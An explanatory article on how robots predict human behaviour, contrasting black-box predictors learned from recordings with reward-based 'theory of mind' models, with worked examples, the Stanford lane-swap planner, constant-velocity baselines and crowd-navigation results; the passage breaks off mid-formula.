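# Modelling people as black boxes in human-robot coordination

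## What does it mean to model a person as a black box?

Human-robot coordination is the part of robotics that deals with robots working beside people, where the result of a robot's action depends on what someone nearby does at the same time. For example, a self-driving car may merge into a lane full of human drivers, a robot arm may pass a part to an assembly worker, or a delivery robot may meet a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. To choose a good action, the robot needs some forecast of what the person will do.

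That forecast can come from a guess about what the person wants. For example, a driver who wants the next exit will probably change lanes. It can also come from a record of past behaviour, which might show that drivers in this position changed lanes eight times in ten, for whatever reason. A *black-box model* of a person uses only such records to map situations to likely actions, and contains no goals or beliefs. The name comes from engineering, where a black box is any system that people describe only by its inputs and outputs. An *objective-based model* instead predicts a person's actions by assuming that the person roughly maximises a score of how good each outcome is. Many papers call this a "theory of mind" or "grey-box" model. The first term comes from psychology, where it means the capacity to explain behaviour by attributing mental states. The second refers to the fact that the model's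 designers fix part of the inside in advance.

Attributing mental states has a long history in robotics. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) traces the idea from studies of primates in 1978, through Scassellati's 2002 paper on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot, to 2018, when *Science Robotics* listed the capacity among the field's grand challenges. Models learned from behaviour alone have developed alongside this work, especially for road traffic, where recordings are plentiful.

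### The coordination problem

A robot that plans needs a *reward function*, a numerical score of how good each outcome is for an agent. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), write the robot's as

r_R(x_R, x_H, u_R, u_H)

where x_R and x_H are the states of the robot and the human (position, speed and heading, for a car) and u_R and u_H are their actions. The robot adds up this reward over its *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead it looks, and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total. It carries out the first action, observes what happened, and plans again.

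The robot does not control u_H, but u_H changes the score, so the robot needs some account of the person's *policy*. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats the problem as a two-player game. The robot and the person each have a reward function (the person's is r_H) that depends on what both of them do, and neither necessarily knows the other's. In principle, the robot could solve this game to predict the person's actions, but Dragan gives three reasons why that fails. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria (pairs of plans that neither player would abandon alone), and the robot cannot tell which one the person is following. Third, people do not make everyday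 decisions by solving games. Practical methods therefore replace the full game with something simpler.

### Three ways to account for the person

The most radical simplification is to have no model of the person at all. In *model-free learning* the robot learns its own behaviour by trial and error. It looks for the policy π_R that maximises

E[ Σ r_R(x_R, x_H, π_R(x), u_H) ]

where E is the average over many trials, x is the joint state of robot and human, and u_H is simply whatever people happened to do in them. Human habits shape the resulting policy, but nobody can find them in it as a separate part. Swamy and colleagues see the attraction in economy: the robot picks up what it needs to know about the world and nothing else.

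A black-box model makes the person's behaviour a separate, inspectable prediction:

u_H = f(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, u_R)

H_R and H_H are the recent histories of the robot's and the person's states and actions, and u_R is the plan the robot is considering. The robot searches for the u_R that earns the most reward, using f to predict the person's actions. The plan u_R must be an input to f, because otherwise the forecast would be the same whether the robot braked or accelerated. Swamy and colleagues used a small neural network for f, with three layers of 128 units, and trained it until its outputs were close to the recorded human actions.

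This way of fitting f is called *behaviour cloning*, which means training a model to reproduce recorded actions directly from the situations in which they occurred. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to teach a robot an expert's skill, but the same method can be used to predict a person's actions. The predictor can also return probabilities instead of a single action, and it should do so in close encounters. When two pedestrians meet, for example, each may pass on the left or on the right, and a forecast that averages the two options would have them walk straight into each other.

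An objective-based model obtains u_H by a detour through the person's preferences. Its designer lists features φ that people might care about, and gives each a weight θ:

r_H = θ · φ(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R)

For drivers, Swamy and colleagues used closeness to other cars, closeness to lane edges, forward progress, harshness of steering and acceleration, and leaving the road. The model predicts that the person will pick the actions with the highest total r_H, given the robot's plan. Only the weights remain to be learned, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's turns, so it can't guide the robot at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning may find that the expert prefers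 fast roads with few stop signs, a preference the robot can apply anywhere. However, many reward functions explain the same routes. For example, weights of zero fit any behaviour, because they make the expert indifferent to everything.

People plainly do not choose the best action every time, so most objective-based work assumes *noisy rationality*, in which better actions are more likely and the probability rises exponentially with value:

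P(u_H | x; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u_H; θ))

Q is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action u_H in situation x. The number β measures how reliably people act on Q. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q. A robot can also use the formula to infer the weights θ from what the person does. It starts with a belief b(θ) about the weights. When it sees the person take action u_H, it multiplies b(θ) by P(u_H | x; θ) and rescales the result, so weights that made the action likely become more probable.

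### A doorway

An invented example shows the difference. A robot and a person approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one of them can fit through at a time. If the robot slows down, it loses 3 points. If it keeps going, it loses nothing when the person yields, but 8 points when the person walks on and the robot has to stop abruptly. In 100 recorded encounters where the robot kept going, the person yielded 70 times.

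The black-box model here is a single number, a 70% chance that the person yields when the robot keeps going. The expected cost of going on is 0.30 × 8 = 2.4, which is less than 3, so the robot goes. Going on stops being the better choice when the yield rate p falls below 62.5%, where (1 − p) × 8 = 3. With a hundred encounters, the 95% margin on the 70% estimate is about nine points either way, which reaches just below that threshold, so the records favour going on, but not conclusively.

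A model-free robot would reach the same behaviour by trying both actions many times and learning that one has an average penalty of about 2.4 and the other 3. It would never represent the 70%, which matters when the task changes. If the robot starts to carry hot soup and the penalty for an abrupt stop is now 12, the planner with the black-box model recalculates (0.30 × 12 = 3.6, which is more than 3) and slows down at the next doorway. The model-free robot would start slowing down only after abrupt stops had spilled some soup.

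An objective-based model would treat the same 70% as evidence about a preference. With two options, noisy rationality becomes

P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better yielding is for the person than walking on. A yield rate of 70% gives βΔ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The data fix only this product: a strong preference carelessly pursued and a weak one reliably pursued look identical. For this doorway the forecast is again 70% and the decision is the same, so the detour has bought nothing yet.

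The model gains an advantage over a black box when the designer splits Δ into features. Suppose that yielding spares the person a near-collision but makes them wait, and that the wait lasted two seconds in those 100 encounters. In another 100, the robot was towing a trailer, the wait was four seconds, and only 50 people yielded, which makes βΔ zero. The two yield rates give two equations, which determine two weights: about 1.69 for avoiding the near-collision and 0.42 for each second of waiting. If the robot next tows a longer load that would take six seconds to pass, the model predicts a yield rate of 30%. Going on would carry a penalty of 5.6, so the robot slows down, although nobody has recorded a six-second wait. A black-box model would also return a figure for six seconds, but only by extending a fitted curve past its last data point. The 30% is an extrapolation too, because it assumes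 that every second of waiting weighs the same. If people politely stand aside for anything with a long trailer, the forecast is wrong, and the designer couldn't tell from the 200 records.

### What a black-box model still assumes

A model that leaves out goals still depends on assumptions about which data matter, because the predictor can respond only to what somebody chose to record. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a black-box predictor for two cars that must swap lanes before a motorway junction. They assumed that each driver can observe all past states and actions of both cars. A state includes positions and speeds, and in one case acceleration, but not a driver's glance over the shoulder.

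The modeller also chooses how much of the past interaction to give the model. Schmerling and colleagues gave their predictor the whole interaction from its start, so that it could pick up traces of a driver's mood, experience or attention. A model given only the present moment makes the same prediction for a hesitant driver and a pushy one if their cars are in the same place. They predicted only 1.5 seconds ahead, in 15 steps of a tenth of a second, because they doubted that anyone should trust interactive predictions over long horizons. Anything that mattered after that had to enter through a hand-written cost term, which they call rather ad hoc.

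A black-box model can still depend on intent through the choice of scenario. The lane-swap model assumes that both drivers are signalling a wish to change lanes. Nothing in the network represents that wish, but the predictions hold only for drivers who have it.

The largest assumption is that future encounters will resemble the recorded ones, so it matters where the data came from. *Off-policy data* come from encounters in which the robot followed a different policy from its current one, or in which a human took its place. *On-policy data* come from encounters in which the robot follows its current policy. (Gammelli and colleagues use the same two terms for learning methods, depending on whether a method improves the policy that is acting or a different one.) If the doorway robot's old software always slowed down, the records would contain no case of the robot keeping going, and any yield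 rate for that action would be guesswork.

This problem is an example of *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A successful planner causes this mismatch itself, because new predictions lead to new robot behaviour and so to situations the old data did not cover. Errors then compound. Swamy and colleagues cite a result that a predictor with error rate ε on its test data can accumulate errors of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the horizon can quadruple the accumulated error. Collecting on-policy data and refitting the model helps, but it requires running a robot with a poor model around people.

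Even plentiful records can mislead. Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020) warn in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* that predictors trained on past recordings may fail to separate correlation from causation. In the doorway, the robot may have kept going mainly when the person was already hanging back. The 70% would then be accurate for those past encounters but a poor prediction of what happens if the robot always keeps going.

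The model omits the reason for an action. It can predict that a worker will reach for the left-hand bin, but it contains no information about whether the worker would like the bin moved closer.

### The case for models of cognition

Dragan (2017) argues for objective-based models by analogy. Robots that deal with people should plan with a theory of mind, just as robots that handle objects plan with a theory of physics. Unlike obstacles, people reason about the robot and react to it. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles keeps out of everyone's way, so it may never merge onto a motorway or may sit indefinitely at a four-way stop.

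The paper reports experiments with progressively less naive models of the person. In one experiment, 234 people recruited online solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot avatar. One version of the robot modelled the person as sharing its objective, computed the best joint plan at the start and stuck to it. Another used the same naive model but recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with this robot finished significantly faster. A third inferred the person's next target from their movements and did better still. In a driving simulator, one car modelled the other driver as responding to its plan in the way that maximised the driver's own reward function. It earned significantly more reward than a car that treated the driver as an obstacle.

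These results show that robots do better when they anticipate people. They are weaker evidence for doing so by modelling people's objectives, because none of the robots used for comparison had a predictor learned from behaviour alone.

Dragan makes that comparison more directly in the slides of a 2019 talk, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*. The slides show the set of all possible policies, with actual human policies filling a small patch of it. A black-box learner has to find that patch from data alone. Assuming that people have intentions, which is roughly what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, narrows the search before any data arrive. Such an assumption is called an *inductive bias*, and the one Dragan uses is noisy rationality.

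The robot can use one formula for many kinds of evidence, which is a practical advantage. For example, if a person presses the stop button, the robot can treat the press as a noisy choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue, as with the two options at the doorway, and update its estimate of what the person wants. The slides apply the same method to demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections.

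The obvious objection is that people are not noisily rational. Dragan does not claim that they are, and the abstract of *Optimizing for coordination with people*, a talk from February 2020, describes human behaviour as "sometimes strategic, often irrational, and nearly always influenceable". Swamy and colleagues, who tested all three options on a simulated driving task, state that real people will not match the model for any setting of θ. This problem is called *misspecification*: a model's built-in assumptions are false of the person it describes. Dragan's answer in the 2019 slides is to estimate β along with the weights. If someone's behaviour looks too foolish under every reward function available to the robot, the robot's model is probably missing something. The estimate of β then drops and the predictions spread out, which guards against overconfidence but does not supply the missing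 feature.

Recent work still assumes that people act on goals but models them less formally. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person whose target it cannot see. For each candidate target, a large language model generates the actions that a person with that target might plausibly take, and the robot compares these with the person's actions so far to estimate the target's probability. The robot does not need to compute an optimal policy for each target, because it relies on what the language model learned from text where earlier methods used a reward function.

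### The case for assuming little

Schmerling and colleagues start from a different feature of human behaviour, which is that people are inconsistent and often choose between distinct actions. A driver who signals a lane change may speed up and pass in front, or brake and drop in behind. A model that assumes the person picks the single best response predicts only one of these actions, and the robot plans as though the other could not happen. Their predictor assumes nothing about which action people prefer, or about what each driver believes the other is thinking. They concede that it needs significantly more data than a model built from first principles, and they expect large-scale industrial recording to provide that data for common situations.

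Noisy rationality allows for forks in principle. Ivanovic and colleagues, who call objective-based models "ontological" and black-box models "phenomenological", grant that noisy rationality could approximate any pattern of behaviour with enough sufficiently complex features. But they object that, in practice, planners built on it have tended to search near one outcome, and designers have tended to use a handful of readable features that describe only the current moment. Adding learned features and memory removes those limits, but the model then loses the readability that was a main reason for having a reward function, and it differs from a black-box model mostly in name.

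So they consider reward-based models effective when data is scarce or the task will change, because these models have few parameters to learn and the preferences may carry over. They favour the black box when there is a lot of data and behaviour depends on what has already happened. They add that every prize winner in a 2020 contest to predict road users' movements, including their own system, was a black box. That is good evidence about forecasting, but they say it was still an open question how best to evaluate such forecasts once a planner depends on them.

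Jung's objection to theory of mind is more philosophical. Suppose someone in a corridor raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the standard account, the observer infers an intention to greet and then responds. Drawing on sociologists who study conversation in fine detail, Jung argues that the gesture becomes a greeting partly because the observer answers it as one. The other person may have no finished meaning in mind for a robot to decode. Robots should therefore rely more on predicting plausible next actions, and on repairing the exchange when a prediction fails. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances but expects it to reach a plateau.

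This supports black-box prediction only in part, since Jung is equally critical of systems that interpret people from the position of an uninvolved observer, and a predictor trained on recordings is usually in that position. Jung also cites 2016 work on autonomous cars by Sadigh and colleagues as proof that a robot can manage traffic by modelling social dynamics without internal states. But according to Dragan, a co-author, the car planned with a reward function for the human driver, which the team had estimated beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning.

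## How does a robot plan with predictions learned from behaviour alone?

In 2017, Schmerling and colleagues at Stanford University built a lane-swapping system in which a robot turns black-box predictions into plans several times a second. It is a useful early example, partly because the team published the recordings and code along with the method.

### The recordings

Public driving datasets did not contain enough examples of this manoeuvre, known as traffic weaving, so the team recorded its own in a driving simulator. Nineteen pairs of people drove 1,105 trials. Each pair had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road, without talking to each other. A speedometer, engine noise and an alarm above 38 m/s (85 mph) discouraged them from treating the simulator like a video game.

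The starting positions left it unclear who should go first. One car started at 29 m/s and the other at the same speed or 2 m/s faster or slower, with the faster car slightly behind. When the left-hand car was faster, it passed in front in 85.7% of trials if it would draw level in one second, but in only 66.7% if it needed three seconds. At equal speeds, it passed in front in 38.2% of trials. Even from the same starting conditions, some drivers went ahead and others held back.

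Each trial lasted about five seconds and was recorded in steps of a tenth of a second. Any step followed by at least 1.5 seconds of recording could serve as a training example, which gave about 35 per trial. Each trial counted twice, because either driver could be treated as "the human", so there were roughly 77,000 examples in total. They are less varied than 77,000 independent examples would be, because neighbouring examples overlap almost completely and all of them come from the same 19 pairs of drivers. The data are also off-policy, because a person filled the role the robot would later take.

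### A predictor with more than one answer

The predictor is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), a type of neural network that can represent several distinct outcomes of one situation. Its input, x, is everything both cars have done so far and the plan the robot is considering for the next 1.5 seconds. Its output, y, is the person's sequence of forward and sideways accelerations over the same period. Training used what the other driver actually did in the next 1.5 seconds in place of the robot's plan.

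Between input and output there is a hidden variable, z, which can take a limited number of values. Each value comes to represent a kind of response, such as speeding up, braking or turning. The network combines them as follows:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of each kind of response in this situation, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of a particular sequence of actions given that kind of response.

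Nobody labels the recordings with values of z. As Ivanovic and colleagues explain in their tutorial on the method, training relies on an extra network, q(z | x, y), which also receives the person's actual response as input and estimates which values of z fit it. For each example, training tries to reduce

−E_q[ log p(y | x, z) ] + KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

E_q is an average over values of z drawn from q, so the first term is large when the network gives the recorded actions a low probability even with a suitable z. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Reducing it brings the estimate made from the situation alone closer to the estimate made with hindsight. The robot does not need q after training.

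A *decoder* then generates the person's actions one step at a time, with each action depending on those already sampled. People vary in timing as well as intent, and this dependence lets one value of z cover differences in timing. Otherwise, braking at the fourth step instead of the third might need a separate value, and the number of values would grow rapidly. The decoder can also choose between distinct actions at each step. When Schmerling and colleagues removed that ability, the model could no longer predict abrupt changes, such as a driver quickly lifting their foot off the accelerator. Adding z to a model that could already choose between distinct actions improved accuracy only slightly, but it sorted the predictions into groups that a person could interpret.

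To guard against compounding errors, the team fed the decoder its own prediction instead of the recorded action in 10% of training steps. In use, the decoder has to build on its own earlier predictions, which may be wrong.

### What goes wrong with an average

A network trained to minimise squared error and output a single forecast tends to predict the average of the responses in its data. An invented example, scored with the Stanford planner's real penalty for near-collisions, shows why that is a problem. A robot and a driver are travelling at the same speed in neighbouring lanes, with the robot 5 metres ahead. The robot is evaluating a plan to accelerate at 4 m/s² and be in the driver's lane 1.5 seconds later. Half of the drivers in similar recordings accelerated at 3 m/s², and the other half braked at the same rate.

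None of the recorded drivers held a steady speed, but the average of their responses is a driver who does. A planner that uses this average predicts that the robot will end up 9.5 metres ahead. The penalty applies only when the cars are less than 8 metres apart lengthwise and less than 2 metres apart sideways, so the planner expects no penalty at that final moment. The gap is actually 12.9 metres if the driver brakes, which brings no penalty, and 6.1 metres if the driver accelerates, which brings a penalty of 1,000 × (9.25 − 6.125) = 3,125. The expected penalty is therefore about 1,560.

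The planner has to average the cost over the possible futures, because the cost of the average future can be very different. Predicting only the most likely response is no safer. Schmerling and colleagues note that planning for a single outcome has already proved dangerous in practice, and cite the official report on a February 2016 accident involving a Google self-driving car.

### The search for a plan

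To keep the search manageable, the robot divides the next 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window it has eight options: it can hold its speed, accelerate at 4 m/s², or brake at 3 or 6 m/s², and it can do any of these while heading for the left or right lane. The robot is already carrying out its action for the first window while it computes, so it only has to choose actions for the other four, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 candidate plans.

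For each plan, the robot draws 16 possible human responses from the predictor and averages the resulting costs. A response with a 5% probability is missing from 44% of such samples, so a risky plan can look good by luck. The robot therefore keeps only the 32 best plans and draws 1,024 responses for each. This second round identifies plans that scored well by luck in the first, but it can't recover good plans that were dropped because of an unlucky sample. In total, the robot simulates 98,304 responses in about a quarter of a second on a single consumer graphics card. It adopts the first open window of the winning plan and begins again, so it has a new plan every 0.3 seconds.

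The robot's objective is separate from the predictor. It penalises near-collisions, hard acceleration and braking, and being away from the target lane, with the lane penalty growing as the road runs out. It rewards the robot when the two cars are drawing apart, because that settles who goes first. It includes no reward for making things easier for the other driver, and Schmerling and colleagues describe the robot as "essentially fending for itself".

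### What happened with people in the loop

People then drove against the robot in the simulator. Early in one encounter, the model predicted that the human would probably accelerate and pass in front if the robot braked, and would probably slow down if the robot accelerated hard. The robot did neither, because there was still time to wait and see, and waiting carried a lower penalty than hard braking or acceleration.

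In another trial the human did little at first. The robot edged towards the lane divider and accelerated, and the human braked and changed lanes behind it near the end of the road. A third trial began similarly, but the human kept accelerating, and the robot braked to let them through.

These trials show that the whole loop runs fast enough to use with a live driver, and that the robot revises its plan when a person does something it had considered less likely. The results are qualitative, so they don't establish whether the robot drives better than one with another kind of predictor. Schmerling and colleagues considered good behaviour in this task nearly impossible to quantify reliably, because a smooth and courteous lane change is neither the fastest nor the safest possible. They also conceded that such a simple scenario may not have required such powerful tools, but they wanted a method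 that could later take in more information, such as gestures or speech.

Their main caveat is that the robot is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data", and they intended the system for normal driving conditions. A driver who fell asleep or swerved around debris would be outside the model's training data, which is one reason the group later added a separate safety controller beneath the planner.

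### The simplest predictor: constant velocity

A much simpler method also predicts from behaviour alone. The *constant velocity model* assumes that a person will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. It needs only the person's last two positions, p_(t−1) and p_t, and predicts the position n steps later as

p_t + n(p_t − p_(t−1))

This model has no training data, only one future and no input for the robot's plan.

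The constant velocity model is nevertheless hard to beat. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared it with then state-of-the-art neural networks. They used video recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and shopping streets. Each method received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The networks were trained on four places and tested on the fifth. The average error is the distance between predicted and actual positions, averaged over all time steps, and the final error is the distance at the last step.

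| Predictor | Forecasts allowed | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, the best single-forecast network | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| Constant acceleration | 1 | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |
| Constant velocity with random changes of direction | best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN, a network that produces varied forecasts | best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |

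For the "best of 20" rows, each method made 20 forecasts and only the closest one counted. The constant-velocity variant drew straight lines in randomly varied directions, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Its lead over Social GAN is less solid than the averages suggest, because Social GAN had lower errors in three of the five places. The scoring is also generous to both methods, because a robot has to act before it knows which of its 20 forecasts is right. A method that scatters its guesses widely can therefore score well and still be of little use to a planner.

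Schöller and colleagues found that the networks did worse partly because they had learned the layout of the training scenes. In four of the recordings most people walked across the picture, while in the fifth, outside a hotel, most walked up and down it. This is a very simple form of covariate shift. A basic network had an average error of 1.59 metres in the hotel scene. When the researchers gave it movements instead of absolute positions, and rotated the training paths at random, the error fell to 0.30 metres.

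Extra information about the pedestrians did not improve the predictions. Networks that received only the last movement did as well as those that received the full 3.2 seconds. Even networks that received the true future positions of a person's 12 nearest neighbours did no better than networks that received no information about the neighbours. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too complex to predict or too weak to affect the average error much.

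The second explanation matters for robots because they run into trouble in the rare cases where someone stops, turns or steps aside, and constant velocity is wrong in those cases. Most people in the recordings were walking more or less straight, with no obvious reaction to anyone, and these easy cases dominate an average. The researchers also expected vehicles to be more predictable than pedestrians, because traffic is much more structured, so their result does not carry over to the lane swap.

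Roboticists still use constant-velocity prediction, and *SANDO* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among unknown moving obstacles, gives a good reason. An error δv in the estimated velocity puts the predicted position off by δv · t after time t, but an error δa in the estimated acceleration puts it off by ½ δa · t². Over 4.8 seconds, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s becomes a position error of about half a metre, whereas an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² becomes one of nearly 6 metres. Acceleration is also harder to measure, which helps explain the poor result for constant acceleration in the table. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) also assumes constant velocity for pedestrians who are walking straight.

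### Learned prediction in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have since become more accurate than constant velocity on the pedestrian recordings. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.20 metres for a recent network called MoFlow, compared with 0.47 metres for constant velocity with random changes of direction, when each method makes 20 forecasts. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table, since plain constant velocity has an error of 0.52 metres in *TrajEvo* and 0.39 in the table.) Networks that make a single forecast have improved too. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) describes one that is compact enough for a mobile robot and has an average error of 0.29 metres. But when a person turns sharply, it predicts a gentler curve, as one would expect from a model that makes only one forecast.

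Much of this lead disappears in unfamiliar places. Zhao and colleagues took networks trained on the standard recordings and tested them on a different dataset. In one comparison, MoFlow's average error was 17.3 pixels, compared with 16.3 for constant velocity with random changes of direction, although MoFlow was closer at the final step. Trajectron++, a successor to the lane-swap predictor from the same Stanford group, had an error of 46.8 pixels. The best network, EigenTrajectory, still beat constant velocity, with an error of 14.5 pixels.

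A short program had the lowest error in that test. Zhao and colleagues had a large language model write and repeatedly revise simple prediction rules, and kept the rules that worked best on the standard recordings. One of these programs makes half of its 20 forecasts by extending the person's recent average velocity with some noise. The other forecasts include curved paths, paths that avoid neighbours, and a cautious fallback in which the person slows down. The programs had an average error of 12.6 pixels on the unfamiliar dataset, but were much less accurate than the best networks on the standard recordings. A black-box predictor can therefore be code that an engineer can read, as well as a large network or a straight-line forecast.

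For vehicles, where interactions matter more, the gains from learning are much larger. In a 2025 contest run by the self-driving car company Waymo, entrants made six forecasts per scene of the joint movements of interacting road users. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. Its closest forecast was off by 0.77 metres on average, compared with 1.91 metres for Waymo's baseline, an older type of recurrent network. Its miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the six forecasts was close enough to what happened under a fairly strict test, was still 38%, compared with 78% for the baseline.

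Part of the difficulty is that every recording contains only one future, even if a driver who yielded might just as well have gone ahead. The usual training method corrects only the forecast closest to the recorded future, so the other five get little guidance and often end up nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues make their network produce forecasts in order, each taking account of the earlier ones. Training rewards the earliest forecast that matches the recording and pushes any later match towards futures not yet covered. In their tests, this change in training reduced misses from 15.0% to 14.6% but increased the average error by about a centimetre. The gain is small, and most of the progress since 2017 probably has other causes.

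One of those causes is scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo's networks on 447,000 hours of driving, with human safety drivers at the wheel. This gave them 541 million training examples, about 7,000 times as many as the Stanford team had. From 5 seconds of history, the networks predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. They work much like language models, except that at each step they choose a small movement for every road user instead of a word. Prediction error fell steadily with more computing power for training, though there was some sign of levelling off.

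Lower error on recordings does not guarantee better driving, and several earlier studies had found little connection between them. Baniodeh and colleagues tested this by adapting their predictors to drive a car in simulation, among replayed traffic and simulated drivers. They counted a 30-second scenario as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing power rose. This is better evidence than forecast error alone, but it comes from one company's simulator, and the measure counts a safe but unusually slow drive as a failure.

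This car's network predicts 128 possible futures for the car itself, as though a human were driving it, whereas the Stanford search scores candidate plans against hand-written criteria. The car follows the predicted path that is closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress along its route. Picking one path instead of blending several avoids averaging two sensible options into a bad one. The black-box model of human drivers has in effect become the robot's own policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes combining prediction and planning in its commercial system, where a single component predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path, along with signals for checking that path.

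*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, warns against reading too much into benchmark results. Most benchmarks give the predictor everyone's exact position, which no real sensor provides, and score its forecasts without testing them in a planner. The survey also finds that most methods become significantly less accurate in settings unlike their training data, as the pedestrian networks did.

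Deployment avoids some of these problems but makes it hard to tell how much prediction contributes. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In November the company temporarily restricted its freeway driving, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Both facts concern the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and safety checks, so neither shows how well its model of other drivers works.

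## What changes when the person reacts to the robot?

People watch the robot and adjust to it, unlike the weather or a traffic light. A pedestrian may step aside because a robot is coming, or speed up to get past it first, so the robot's plan changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. The constant velocity model leaves out this effect, and so do most current forecasting networks for traffic, according to *INTERACT* (2026), which describes a planner for self-driving cars.

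### Why robots freeze in crowds

When a robot's forecasts leave out people's reactions, its planner can rate every path forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, although a usable path usually exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this in *Unfreezing the robot*, and roboticists call it the *freezing robot problem*.

The obvious suspect is uncertainty. The area that each person might occupy grows with every second of the forecast, until these areas cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to sharpen the forecast for each person. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, shows why this can't be enough. Suppose the robot knows everyone's future path exactly. The cost of its own path f_R is then

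c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n)

where f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people. Those paths are fixed, so the robot can vary only f_R. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, and in a dense enough crowd there is no gap left. Adding realistic uncertainty only makes things worse.

In a robot's calculations, just a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block its way, even if they would willingly move apart to let it through. In one of Trautman's trials in a university cafeteria, the robot swung so wide to make way for people that it hit a wall.

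People get through crowds because others make room for them. Trautman therefore added the robot to the forecast as one more pedestrian:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n)

Each p(f_i | z_i) is a forecast for one walker alone, based on the positions observed so far. The term ψ couples the walkers through a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²) for every pair at every time step, where d is the distance between them and h sets how much space they keep. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Combinations of paths that involve a collision therefore become very unlikely, while those in which everyone gives way a little remain plausible. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it.

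This model only partly fits either category. Its forecasts for single walkers use settings learned from recorded walks, but Trautman wrote the avoidance rule by hand. The fullest version also estimates which food station each person is heading for.

Trautman tested the approach in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. Trautman and Patel reproduce the main counts in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. A run was unsafe if the robot could not get through the crowd without a collision. That happened in 80 of 126 runs (63%) with a planner that ignored cooperation, 25 of 89 (28%) with the cooperative model, and 21 of 108 (19%) when that model also included destinations. The gap is partly due to chance, because the non-cooperative planner had a larger share of its runs at high densities. The results for the model with destinations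 imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe at the same mix of densities. That is about half the non-cooperative planner's rate, compared with about a third in the raw counts. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners usually failed.

### Forecasts that depend on the robot's plan

Another remedy is to make a separate forecast for each plan the robot is considering. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls this *conditional behaviour prediction*, and the Stanford lane-swap predictor is an example.

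Suppose a robot car needs a 12-metre gap to enter the next lane, but the cars there are 8 metres apart. An unconditional forecast keeps the gap at 8 metres whatever the robot does, so it predicts a collision for every merge and the robot waits indefinitely. A conditional forecast might give a 70% chance that the driver behind drops back if the robot signals and edges towards the line, and a 5% chance if it stays in the middle of its lane. That makes edging over worth trying, and the robot can still pull back if the driver doesn't make room.

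Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, tested conditional forecasts on a real robot. Five people walked across a room while the robot headed for a goal they did not know. For each of 17 candidate manoeuvres, the robot drew 30 possible futures from Trajectron++. It then looked for the manoeuvre with the lowest value of, roughly,

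E[J] + (σ/2) · Var(J)

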